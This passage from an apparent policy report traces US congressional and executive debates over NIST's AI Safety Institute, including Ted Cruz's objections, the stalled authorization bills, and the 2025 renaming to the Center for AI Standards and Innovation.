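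In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about research grants it was planning for the institute. They criticized NIST for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competitive process, according to VentureBeat, which cited Politico's reporting.

The lawmakers did not name the intended recipients. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that RAND was one, citing two people with knowledge of the plans. In the letter's footnotes, the lawmakers also cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as a worrying example of research that had not been peer reviewed.

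The lawmakers were right to object. An agency that chooses research partners without competition can keep hearing from the same small group, and outsiders have no chance to offer better work. But the lawmakers wanted to improve the institute, not close it. Two months later, several of them, including Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrats Haley Stevens and Zoe Lofgren, asked for $10 million to establish it, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024).

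### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are an important test of Cruz's theory. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. A startup can build on one without paying OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access to models they keep private. If the institute had wanted to protect those two companies, it would have had good reason to discourage open weights.

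The institute's first draft guidance on misuse caused difficulties for open-weight developers. It advised developers to keep watching for misuse after release, which a company can do on its own servers but not on other people's computers. A company also can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. The institute addressed this criticism in its second draft, in January 2025, by adding advice for open models. It also emphasized that developers should consider how much risk a model adds to what is already available.

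Other evidence also counts against the theory. On July 30, 2024, the day before Cruz's statement, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, recommended against restricting open-weight models for the time being. The institute used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 in a joint testing exercise with its foreign partners. Cruz did not accuse the institute of threatening open-source AI, and mentioned it in his statement only to warn that China was using it to catch up.

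### David Sacks and Anthropic

The argument returned in October 2025, four months after the institute was renamed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

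People with money at stake joined both sides. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and acknowledged that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed Sacks. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) also quoted White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to make rules for the whole country.

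Anthropic's chief executive responded on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He defended the company's support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. He wrote that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also said that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because tens of thousands of them were customers, that it preferred a single federal standard, and that it had hired from both parties.

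The exemption is his best answer, since it puts most startups in the second row of the table above. He overstated it slightly, because smaller companies that train frontier models still have some duties under SB 53, such as reporting serious incidents. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, too high for the exemption, so it had accepted a rule that applied to itself.

His point about customers is weaker. Anthropic gains when startups buy access to Claude, but not when they train competing models. It could want a thriving market for AI applications and still be glad to have fewer rivals.

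Sacks was mostly attacking Anthropic's support for state laws, not the former institute. His charge would apply more directly to a federal office if testing became compulsory. According to Capital Brief, Amodei said in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing, though he denied wanting to ban open-weight models.

In August Amodei answered criticism from Gavin Baker, an investor who had spoken on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and that the effect of regulation "really depends" on its content. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", where models would wait in long queues for approval, Kahn reported.

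Amodei was right that the effect depends on the details, and for the same reason Sacks's worry about queues deserves an answer. A test that takes two days, costs the developer nothing and applies only to a few of the most capable models would do little harm to competition. If the test takes six months and the developer has to pay for it, a large company can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a startup with one product might run out of money.

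### What would prove capture

Proving that the institute protected large AI companies would take more than evidence of friendly relations between companies and officials. Stronger evidence would be documents showing that a large developer persuaded the institute to adopt advice because it would burden rivals. Evidence that the institute softened or hid bad results for companies it worked with would also count, as would a case in which a small developer lost sales because a buyer insisted on a test the developer could not obtain. No such evidence has become public.

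The institute's best-known results are evidence against the claim that it would have protected large AI companies from competition. It reported that simple jailbreaks defeated the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases, which did not help a company that marketed itself on safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic got free testing by government experts before a release, while their smaller rivals did not. They could also tell customers about the testing. The advantage was modest, because much of the test material was public and a smaller developer could run many of the same tests itself.

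## Why did other Republicans back the institute, and what did Cruz change?

The Republicans who sponsored the bills to authorize the institute saw voluntary testing as an alternative to regulation, and they wanted Americans to write the tests that other countries would use. Cruz could not stop the Senate bill in committee, but he added a ban on federal guidance about equity in AI. That December, he was one of a few Republican senators who kept the bill out of larger legislation that Congress had to pass.

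### The conservative case for a testing office

When Young and Cantwell introduced the Senate bill in April 2024, Young said that voluntary standards would create "a fertile environment for AI innovation" while accounting for the risks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, made a similar case in September for the House version and eight other AI bills. "They don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements," he told his committee, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (2024).

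DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* reports that competition with China and other adversaries came up repeatedly when the Senate committee met in July. Tests tend to spread along with the products built to pass them. If foreign customers come to expect a test designed in London or Beijing, American developers have to build for it. More than 45 organizations made this argument in a letter two days before the vote, warning that without the institute the country "risks ceding leadership to other countries (allies and adversaries alike)" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*).

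Cruz accepted part of this argument. In his opening statement he complained that China influenced international standards bodies, and he praised a bill on the subject by Blackburn and Democrat Mark Warner. But he thought China would be happy to watch Congress handicap American AI companies. The institute's tests were voluntary, though, so they could slow only the companies that chose to take them. The sponsors' case was also uncertain, because the institute was less than a year old and nobody knew whether other countries would adopt its tests.

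Blackburn's reasons were more local. She wanted Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in her home state of Tennessee, to help test AI and develop new materials, and she hoped AI would help detect fentanyl and secure the border. She also presented the bill as deregulatory, because it called for a study of federal rules that held AI back. Wicker joined as a sponsor two days before the vote. The committee's announcements quote Young and Blackburn but not him.

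In the House, Jay Obernolte, a former video game developer with a master's degree in AI, made the most developed case for the institute. He said at an Amazon Web Services event on December 4, 2024, that Congress should regulate AI in "bite-sized pieces" and leave most of the work to agencies that already oversee particular industries. Those agencies would need good tests, and he wanted the institute to take the lead in developing them. Protecting the institute was a top priority for him, according to Nextgov's *Forthcoming House AI report will call for incremental regulation* (2024). MeriTalk reported that he told the audience the institute would be "very critical" to American success in AI.

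His fellow panelist Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, gave a blunter reason for wanting expertise in the government. He said some agencies knew AI well but others "have a hard time spelling AI", and that they should fix their own problems before telling companies what to do.

Obernolte and Cruz agreed on more than their votes suggest. Cruz wanted AI legislation to be "incremental and targeted", and Obernolte called his own approach "incrementalism". Obernolte also disliked parts of Biden's order, including the use of emergency powers to make developers disclose what their models could do. They disagreed about whether regulators should use the tests NIST wrote. Cruz feared that they would, while Obernolte expected them to and thought they would write better and narrower rules as a result. The institute's tests were voluntary for companies, but Obernolte's plan depended on other agencies using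 them, so it does not fully resolve Cruz's complaint.

Dean Ball, an analyst on the right at the Mercatus Center, had argued that a Republican administration could take on major AI risks more easily than a Democratic one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors technological innovation but is not conservative, also supported the bill. A week after the bill's introduction, the center's *Letter in Support of the “The Future of AI Innovation Act”* (2024) backed making the institute permanent.

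The Senate bill contained several limits that a conservative could like. The text is in the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024):

- The institute's director would get no new enforcement powers.
- Only the institute could see information that a company shared with it in confidence, and the public could not obtain it through a records request.
- No organization under the control of the Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean government could use the institute's resources.
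- China could not join the standards alliances set up under the bill until the US trade representative found that it was keeping its World Trade Organization commitments.
- A testing program run jointly with the Energy Department, which would cover hacking and weapons threats, would end after seven years.

### The vote on July 31, 2024

The committee had trouble getting to a vote on its AI bills. It pulled some from a meeting planned for May and postponed the later meeting several times. The day before it met, an industry source said Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours that other senators did not want to spend, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024).

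Most of Cruz's proposals failed. The committee rejected his attempts to repeal Biden's order and to bar environmental assessments. He had complained at the meeting that NIST listed environmental impacts among the risks of generative AI. His most drastic amendment would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and anything similar. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that no other senator supported it. Some Republicans on the committee wanted Biden's order gone, but evidently not enough to give up the bill.

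The senators then approved the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of who opposed it. That day they also approved the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data, by a roll call vote of 19 to 7, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024).

Before that final vote, the committee had accepted at least one of Cruz's amendments, also by voice vote. Transformer reported that several passed. One may have been a section on temporary fellows, people who work at an agency without being federal employees. It would require fellows working on AI to certify that they would not perform core government functions, and inspectors general to check every year who was paying them. The bill does not name the section's author, but Cruz was looking into outside funding for such fellows that summer.

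### The ban on equity guidance

The amendment that drew attention became section 304 of the bill. It would give the president seven days after the bill became law to forbid federal agencies from issuing any rule, policy or guidance on AI that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of thirteen ideas.

The first nine are general statements about race and sex, such as that one race is superior to another, that the United States is fundamentally racist, or that a person is to blame for what other members of the same race did in the past. They closely follow a list in Trump's September 2020 order on diversity training, which Biden had revoked. NIST had not endorsed any of these statements in its AI guidance, so banning them would have changed little in that guidance.

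The last four deal with AI itself. Agencies could no longer encourage the following:

- designing AI "in an equitable way" that prevents disparate impacts;
- changing the data that developers use in order to prevent disparate impacts;
- assessing an AI system for disparate impact or equity before using it;
- having agencies review developers' data to make sure that the technology fits the agency's view of "bias or misinformation" and takes no position contrary to the government's.

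A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but burdens one group more than others. For example, a hiring program that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment may reject more women than men, even though nobody programmed it to use sex as a factor.

The ban covered recommendations as well as requirements, so it would have applied to NIST's voluntary advice. NIST would probably have had to withdraw parts of the Generative AI Profile, such as the suggestion that developers adjust their models to reduce bias. But none of the ban's thirteen items concerns hacking, weapons or jailbreaks, so the institute could have continued the tests it published that fall.

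The ban would have done less about misinformation than Cruz's speeches might suggest. Its last item is about agencies checking the data that developers use, but the passage in the Profile that best supported his fears suggested that companies themselves filter "false" content out of their models' output. A NIST lawyer could have argued that the ban still allowed this advice. That is a large gap if Cruz mainly wanted to stop officials from influencing what chatbots say.

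### Why Democrats accepted it

A committee spokesperson told FedScoop that Cantwell, the Democratic chair, had accepted the amendment rather than give Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric and delay committee progress", according to IT Brew. The spokesperson added that there would be many chances to fix the bill, and that the other Republican senators had supported the decision. The concern about delay is plausible, since Cruz had filed dozens of amendments and the agenda included dozens of other bills. Accepting the amendment also meant that Cantwell sent the Senate a bill containing a ban that many in her party would have hated.

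Cruz saw the amendment as a way to undo Biden's policies. At the same meeting, he criticized NIST for describing the worsening of "historical, societal and systemic biases" as an extraordinary risk of generative AI. People who share his view can argue that equalizing results between groups may require developers to treat individuals differently because of their race or sex. Google's attempt to adjust Gemini for diversity had gone badly earlier that year.

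Opponents thought the amendment threatened civil rights protections across the government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data science professor at Brown University who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said it "doesn't just destroy the bill". He thought it also gutted Biden's order, the White House budget office's AI guidance for agencies, and any future federal action on AI.

That last part is an exaggeration, since agencies could still have acted on AI in many ways that have nothing to do with equity. But his concern had a solid legal basis. Since 1991, federal employment law has expressly allowed workers to sue over some practices that have a disparate impact. Section 304 would have barred the agency that enforces that law from encouraging employers to check their hiring software for disparate impact, even though employers would still have had to obey the law.

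The amendment would have restricted federal agencies and left developers free to decide what their models say, though IT Brew described it as barring generative AI from promoting certain ideas about race.

The Republican sponsors kept supporting the bill after the amendment passed, and Blackburn was still promoting it a week later in the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024). Cruz remained unconvinced, even though he had added his own limits to the bill. Young and Cantwell introduced a new version in February 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which kept the section on temporary fellows but dropped the ban.

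### A House bill without "safety" in the name

Obernolte introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act on September 9, 2024, with Lucas and two Democrats, Ted Lieu and Zoe Lofgren. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) would have established a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST. The name dropped the word "safety," but according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9497* (2024), the center was still to lead in studying the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems.

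At the committee's meeting two days later, neither Obernolte nor Lucas explained the name. Obernolte stressed that the center's standards would be voluntary and based on consensus, with advice from a large group of outside organizations. Lucas said the bill would help ensure that AI around the world "reflects our values".

Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, voted for the bill but was disappointed that it renamed an institute the Biden administration was already setting up. She acknowledged that the change might seem cosmetic and that the mission would stay the same, but she expected the new name to cause confusion at home and abroad.

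Obernolte probably wanted a name that would bother fewer Republicans. Young later took a similar approach to the Senate bill, telling Axios in December that he would be "happy to call it something else" and edit the text to meet anyone's concerns. In the same interview, he claimed that nobody had ever offered a substantive objection to the idea. That was unfair to Cruz, who had offered several, though many were really about Biden's order.

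Democrats also objected to the bill's $10 million authorization, which Lofgren said significantly underfunded the work. Haley Stevens of Michigan contrasted it with the more than $100 million Britain had put into its own institute and the $50 million Canada had pledged, and blamed "political constraints". The committee approved the bill by voice vote, with the funding still at $10 million.

### Why neither bill became law

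Apart from Cruz, the House bill also faced resistance from Republican leaders in the House. In June 2024, Majority Leader Steve Scalise met with Republican committee chairs and members of the party's AI working group. A person in the room said afterward that House Republicans would not support bills that set up agencies, required licenses, funded research or burdened new developers, according to Axios' *AI regulation hits a wall in the House* (2024). Obernolte confirmed part of this on the record, telling Fox News that Scalise had made his position clear on licensing and on "spinning up new federal agencies, new bureaucracy".

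Obernolte's bill required no licenses, but it would have written a new center into law and authorized money for research. Lucas's committee approved it anyway in September, though the full House never voted on it.

The Senate committee advanced the bill just before the August recess in an election year, which made passage very unlikely, according to Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024). After the election, supporters hoped to pass it as part of the annual defense bill.

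In December, Axios reported that a few Senate Republican holdouts had kept lawmakers from adding several AI measures, including the bill to authorize the institute, to must-pass legislation. It named Cruz as one of the holdouts and said he considered the bills an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, blamed Senate Republicans more broadly. He said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election. Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party, and Axios did not say whether his agreement with Johnson covered the institute.

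Congress passed the defense bill on December 18. The bill's AI provisions covered defense agencies' own use of the technology, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). On the same day, Cantwell formally sent the institute bill to the full Senate, with Cruz's ban still in it. The Congressional Budget Office also delivered its cost estimate for the House version, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), but both steps came far too late to affect the outcome.

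Cruz's influence is partly a matter of inference. Party leaders usually add another committee's measure to the defense bill only if that committee's senior members from both parties agree. Cruz could therefore probably have blocked the institute bill at this stage even though he could not defeat it in committee, and his colleagues had little reason to oppose an incoming chairman. Wicker, the senior Republican on the committee that writes the Senate's defense bill, supported the institute bill, but no public record shows how hard he pushed for it.

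If Cruz had dropped his objection, the other holdouts might still have blocked the bill. House leaders, who had spent months resisting anything that looked like a new agency, would also have had to accept it. After Trump won, Republicans with doubts had reason to wait a few weeks and let the new administration decide what to do with Biden's institute. The dispute over section 304 does not appear to have stopped the bill, because negotiations never got far enough for Democrats to try to remove that section.

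Both Republican sponsors planned to try again. At a House Science Committee hearing in February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, Obernolte recalled the previous year's effort and said, "We're going to try again this year" (Baksh, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, 2025).

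## How far did the objections shape the 2025 renaming?

The objection about speech shaped how the Trump administration described the renaming and much of what it cut from NIST's AI work. The renaming did not address the complaint about incumbents. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also set up the new center without a vote in Congress, much as Raimondo had set up the institute. No public account explains who chose the new name or why. The administration had several reasons, independent of Cruz, to change the institute, and some good reasons to keep an office that tested AI models.

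### Trump's order and Vance's speech

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's order. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), as the new order is titled, calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also sets a national policy of strengthening America's AI dominance to promote "human flourishing", economic competitiveness and national security. The Republican platform had used the phrase "human flourishing" six months earlier.

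Trump told his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to write an AI action plan within 180 days and to review everything that agencies had done "pursuant to" Biden's order. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

The order does not mention NIST or the institute, but the Commerce Department had advertised the institute's connection to Biden's order so often that reviewers could easily have included it in their review. The White House does not appear to have published the results, so the public does not know whether the reviewers recommended a new name.

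On February 11, Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He repeated two of the three objections, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would stay free from ideological bias and not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He also complained that a European law made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He said that protecting a child from a predator online is quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government considers false.

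He also said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". In a passage quoted in All Global News' *JD Vance on AI*, he argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, officials should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. Vance had made much the same point as a senator in July 2024, so he need not have got the idea from Cruz.

Free-market and business groups liked the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of Europe's cautious, "speech-limiting" regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

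Nobody from the institute went to Paris with the American delegation, and its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure that month. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, noted that days after the summit Britain renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or disinformation. British ministers had no reason to please Cruz, though they may have wanted to please Washington. Their decision showed that a government could drop the word "safety" and the work on bias while still testing models, and Lutnick did something similar less than four months later.

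### Staff cuts and new terms for the consortium

In the week that Lutnick took office, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees. The cuts were part of a wider campaign by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency and applied to employees still in their probationary period, usually their first year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation, so Meyer thought the cuts might end it. By March, dozens of NIST employees had lost their jobs.

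Republicans reacted differently to the reports. Young stressed NIST's importance but did not directly criticize the cuts. Cruz said he was not worried and expected every agency to face cuts, according to FGS Global (2025). In that response, he neither defended the institute nor demanded its closure.

In March, WIRED reported that NIST had changed the agreement for members of the institute's consortium. EMEA Tribune republished the article as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also removed a reference to developing tools to authenticate content, trace its origin and label it as synthetic. NIST instead asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It asked one working group to develop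 testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

Most of the new language comes from Trump's order of January 23. The deletions fit Cruz's complaint that officials had defined safety to include bias and misinformation. But NIST went further than that complaint required when it also deleted language about labeling AI-made pictures, since such labels do not stop anyone from expressing an opinion.

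The wording changed in the research agreement with outside organizations, not in the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. WIRED could not establish whether the change would have much effect on most researchers' work.

Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a member of the institute's consortium, told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She was not surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist". Hers is the closest to an inside account from that spring, but she was an outside collaborator, and WIRED could not confirm that David Sacks or anyone else at the White House had taken part. If she was right, the institute's managers may have adopted the administration's language to protect the rest of their work.

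### Reading Lutnick's statement

Lutnick announced the renaming on June 3, 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he presented it as a reform made under Trump's direction that would produce a "pro-innovation, pro-science" center inside NIST.

In his best-known sentence, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick charged that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He did not say who had done this or give an example. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but the institute's standards had been voluntary, and the compulsory reporting of safety tests had ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in January.

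The choice of "national security" is also odd, because Cruz had complained about the word "safety", and national security was the part of the institute's work that Republicans disliked least. In the next sentence, Lutnick promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick had freed innovators from standards while still holding them to some.

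The list of tasks that follows is much more precise, and it shows more continuity than the accusation suggests. The table compares these tasks with the institute's work and with the October 2024 memorandum in which Biden gave the institute its testing mandate.

| | Before the renaming | Lutnick's statement | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Speech, since critics distrusted the word "safety" |
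| Stated purpose | Develop the science and standards of safe AI | Evaluate AI and "enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping systems secure | Speech, and the general dislike of regulation |
| Risks to test for | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, models that act on their own; bias and free expression where appropriate | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Speech |
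| Foreign governments | Joint testing and research with similar bodies | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Cruz's complaint about European rules |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |
| Role with industry | Main government contact for voluntary testing | "Industry's primary point of contact" for testing and research | None |
| Legal basis | Decision by the Commerce Department | Decision by the Commerce Department | None |

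The word "demonstrable" probably matters most for the center's testing. In July 2024 Cruz dismissed the existential dangers of AI as "all theoretical", and limiting the center to demonstrable risks seems consistent with his view. Lutnick's list omitted the risk of models acting on their own, which Biden's memorandum had included. But he introduced his three risks with "such as", so the center could still test for that risk if its staff could show that it was real.

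Lutnick also added work that the objectors had not asked for, which took up a third of the center's task list. The center would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, study how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in them.

Policy toward foreign governments changed more sharply. The institute had helped set up an international network for shared testing, while the center was to resist other countries' rules and secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. In his November 2024 letter to Garland, Cruz had warned that cooperation of this kind would bring European speech rules to the United States. Vance had made a similar complaint in Paris, and it is hard to tell whether Lutnick was following Cruz, Vance or neither.

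### The objections that Lutnick left alone

Lutnick's statement doesn't mention incumbents, startups or competition among American companies. Cruz had objected to a bureaucracy that large AI companies welcomed and that drew its staff from their circles. By that reasoning, the center Lutnick described looks, if anything, more exposed to capture, because it would be industry's main contact, make agreements with developers and help companies write voluntary standards.

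Lutnick presented the center that evening at a black-tie gala in Washington for people in AI and AI policy. According to the Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he described it as a place where people would "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". He also told the guests that he needed them to be "the drivers" of his wider plans for data centers and job training. None of this proves capture, but Cruz would probably have objected if a Democrat had spoken this way.

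Conservatives had noticed Vance's promise to protect small developers, which The Daily Signal highlighted in its account of the speech. Lutnick could have responded by offering free tests to startups, publishing the terms of every testing agreement, or barring officials from joining a company soon after testing its models.

Cruz said an AI safety bureaucracy would give large companies an advantage. The closest thing to an answer came in July, outside the center. According to Curl's list of tasks in the AI Action Plan, the White House gave NIST a part in improving the financial market for computing power. A better market could help startups rent chips without long contracts they cannot afford. That would address one real advantage of large companies, but not the one Cruz described.

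The renaming did not address the objection about Congress either. Critics had said that the institute lacked legitimacy because the administration had set it up without Congress, and Lutnick then changed its name and mission without Congress too. In a hearing document, the House Science Committee (2026) wrote simply that he "restructured the institute and its responsibilities". Cruz does not seem to have objected to Lutnick's method, which supports the earlier reading that he minded the content of Biden's policy more than how Biden made it.

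### What the AI Action Plan told NIST to delete

In July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. One section is about free speech and "American values". According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to remove the subjects of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

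Cruz had complained about all three. He raised misinformation in his letters, and equity and environmental assessments in his July 2024 amendments. At Lutnick's confirmation hearing in January 2025, Cruz criticized NIST for putting climate change information in its AI guidance, as The Hill's *Lutnick says he won't dismantle NOAA as called for in Project 2025* reported. These three topics are the closest match between his objections and anything the administration did to NIST.

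The match with Cruz's amendments is weaker evidence of his influence than it looks, because the administration was removing the same subjects across the federal government. Departments had begun deleting documents about diversity within weeks of Trump's inauguration. An official who had never heard of the amendments could have produced the same three items by applying the president's general policies to an AI document.

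The instruction names the framework, but Cruz's best evidence, the advice to filter out "false" content, was in the Generative AI Profile. NIST could reasonably treat the Profile as part of the framework, but someone who read the instruction literally could leave that advice in place.

The White House applied the concern about speech unevenly. According to Wikwiand's *AI Action Plan*, it also asked the center to check whether Chinese models followed the Communist Party's messaging, and told agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free from "top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing the day the plan came out. These steps involved the government more deeply in judging models' political output than the institute's published tests had.

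### Was the change mostly cosmetic?

MeriTalk called the 2025 renaming a rebranding that would not abandon safety concerns. NBC News said it was unclear whether the center would operate very differently (NBC News Clone copied the report as *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*). Carvao thought the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards while shifting the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

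The administration had very little to remove from the institute's testing when it renamed the institute in 2025. The institute's published tests of Claude and o1 had covered hacking, biology, software work and, for Claude, jailbreaks. A center restricted to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons could run nearly all of those tests again, and the institute had already left misinformation out of its safeguards test.

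Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society disagreed. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), she argued that the institute had meant to work with universities and civil society as well as companies, while the center would mainly serve industry. She feared the government was abandoning research on bias and discrimination, which she considered AI's best-documented harms, because it did not see them as threats to the nation.

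Oduro's own history shows that this shift had begun under Biden. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, she asked for every planned working group to consider issues such as bias, not just the proposed group on society and technology. NIST did not adopt her suggestion, and it later turned that group into one on safety and security. She also wrote that NIST's work under Biden's order often dealt inadequately with bias, whereas Cruz thought the agency was preoccupied with it.

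Oduro is right that the work narrowed, though more in the consortium than in the testing. One of the institute's founding tasks was to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and the March agreement dropped related work. Losing joint research abroad could also matter, because the institute had run its most important tests with British colleagues.

The consortium kept "safety" in its name until May 2026, almost a year after Lutnick's announcement. FedScoop reported that NIST attributed the change to the AI Action Plan, and that one of the consortium's six new groups would study the "bias and limitations" of generative tools. NIST was also restarting a group on chemical and biological security, so the consortium had apparently stopped work for a time on two of the risks Lutnick had listed. An administration that urgently wanted to remove the word "safety", or to concentrate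 on weapons, would probably have acted faster.

### What officials told Cruz's committee

Since January 2025, Cruz has chaired the Senate committee that holds confirmation hearings for the leaders of the Commerce Department and NIST, so he could ask each nominee what would happen to NIST's AI work. These hearings are the best public evidence of his influence, and they show less of it than his position might suggest.

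Lutnick appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on January 29, 2025. According to the transcript, *Nomination of Howard Lutnick* (2025), Cruz asked in his opening round about Lutnick's business interests, radio spectrum and offshore drilling. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, asked about AI regulation. Lutnick replied that the department's cybersecurity standards were the best in the world and that it should do the same for AI: "Let's use what we are great at and leverage that again".

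He similarly told Ted Budd of North Carolina that America should set AI standards for the world to meet. Cruz's staff highlighted that answer afterward in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senators Agree, Howard Lutnick Will Refocus Commerce Department on American Innovation* (2025), a summary that mentions neither censorship nor the institute.

At the gala in June, Lutnick introduced the center by saying "let's embrace what we're great at". The resemblance suggests that the idea of a standards center was largely his own, or at least that he had it before he took office. He had also told senators that NIST had some of the world's greatest scientists and that they understood AI. Supporters of AI safety had found him encouraging. Axios (2025) reported that five groups, including the Future of Life Institute, wrote in support of his nomination. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the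 five, had noted that he would have the final say over the department's AI programs.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice for science adviser, appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on February 25. In written questions in the committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025), Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska recalled that Kamala Harris had included bias, discrimination and disinformation among the threats of AI when she unveiled the institute. He objected that some of these harms belonged to "social policy" rather than science. Kratsios replied only that he favored guidance based on risks in particular industries and uses. But Kratsios, one of the officials in charge of reviewing Biden's AI policies, had told Sullivan in an earlier answer that he might make the science behind testing large language models a research priority, and the institute did this kind of research.

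Cruz brought up the institute on May 1, about a month before the renaming, when he questioned Paul Dabbar, the nominee for deputy commerce secretary. The exchange is near the end of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Paul Dabbar* (2025). Cruz accused NIST and the institute of copying the EU by policing "misinformation" as part of measuring AI's risks. He asked how Dabbar would return NIST to its "apolitical statutory mission" and eliminate "Trojan horse social policy".

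Dabbar answered mildly that NIST led the world in setting standards and measuring technologies, and should probably stick to what it did well rather than expand into other areas. Cruz replied, "Terrific." Cruz had not asked for a new name or for the institute's closure, and Dabbar had not promised either. The new center fit what Dabbar had described, but it also fit what Lutnick had told Thune three months earlier.

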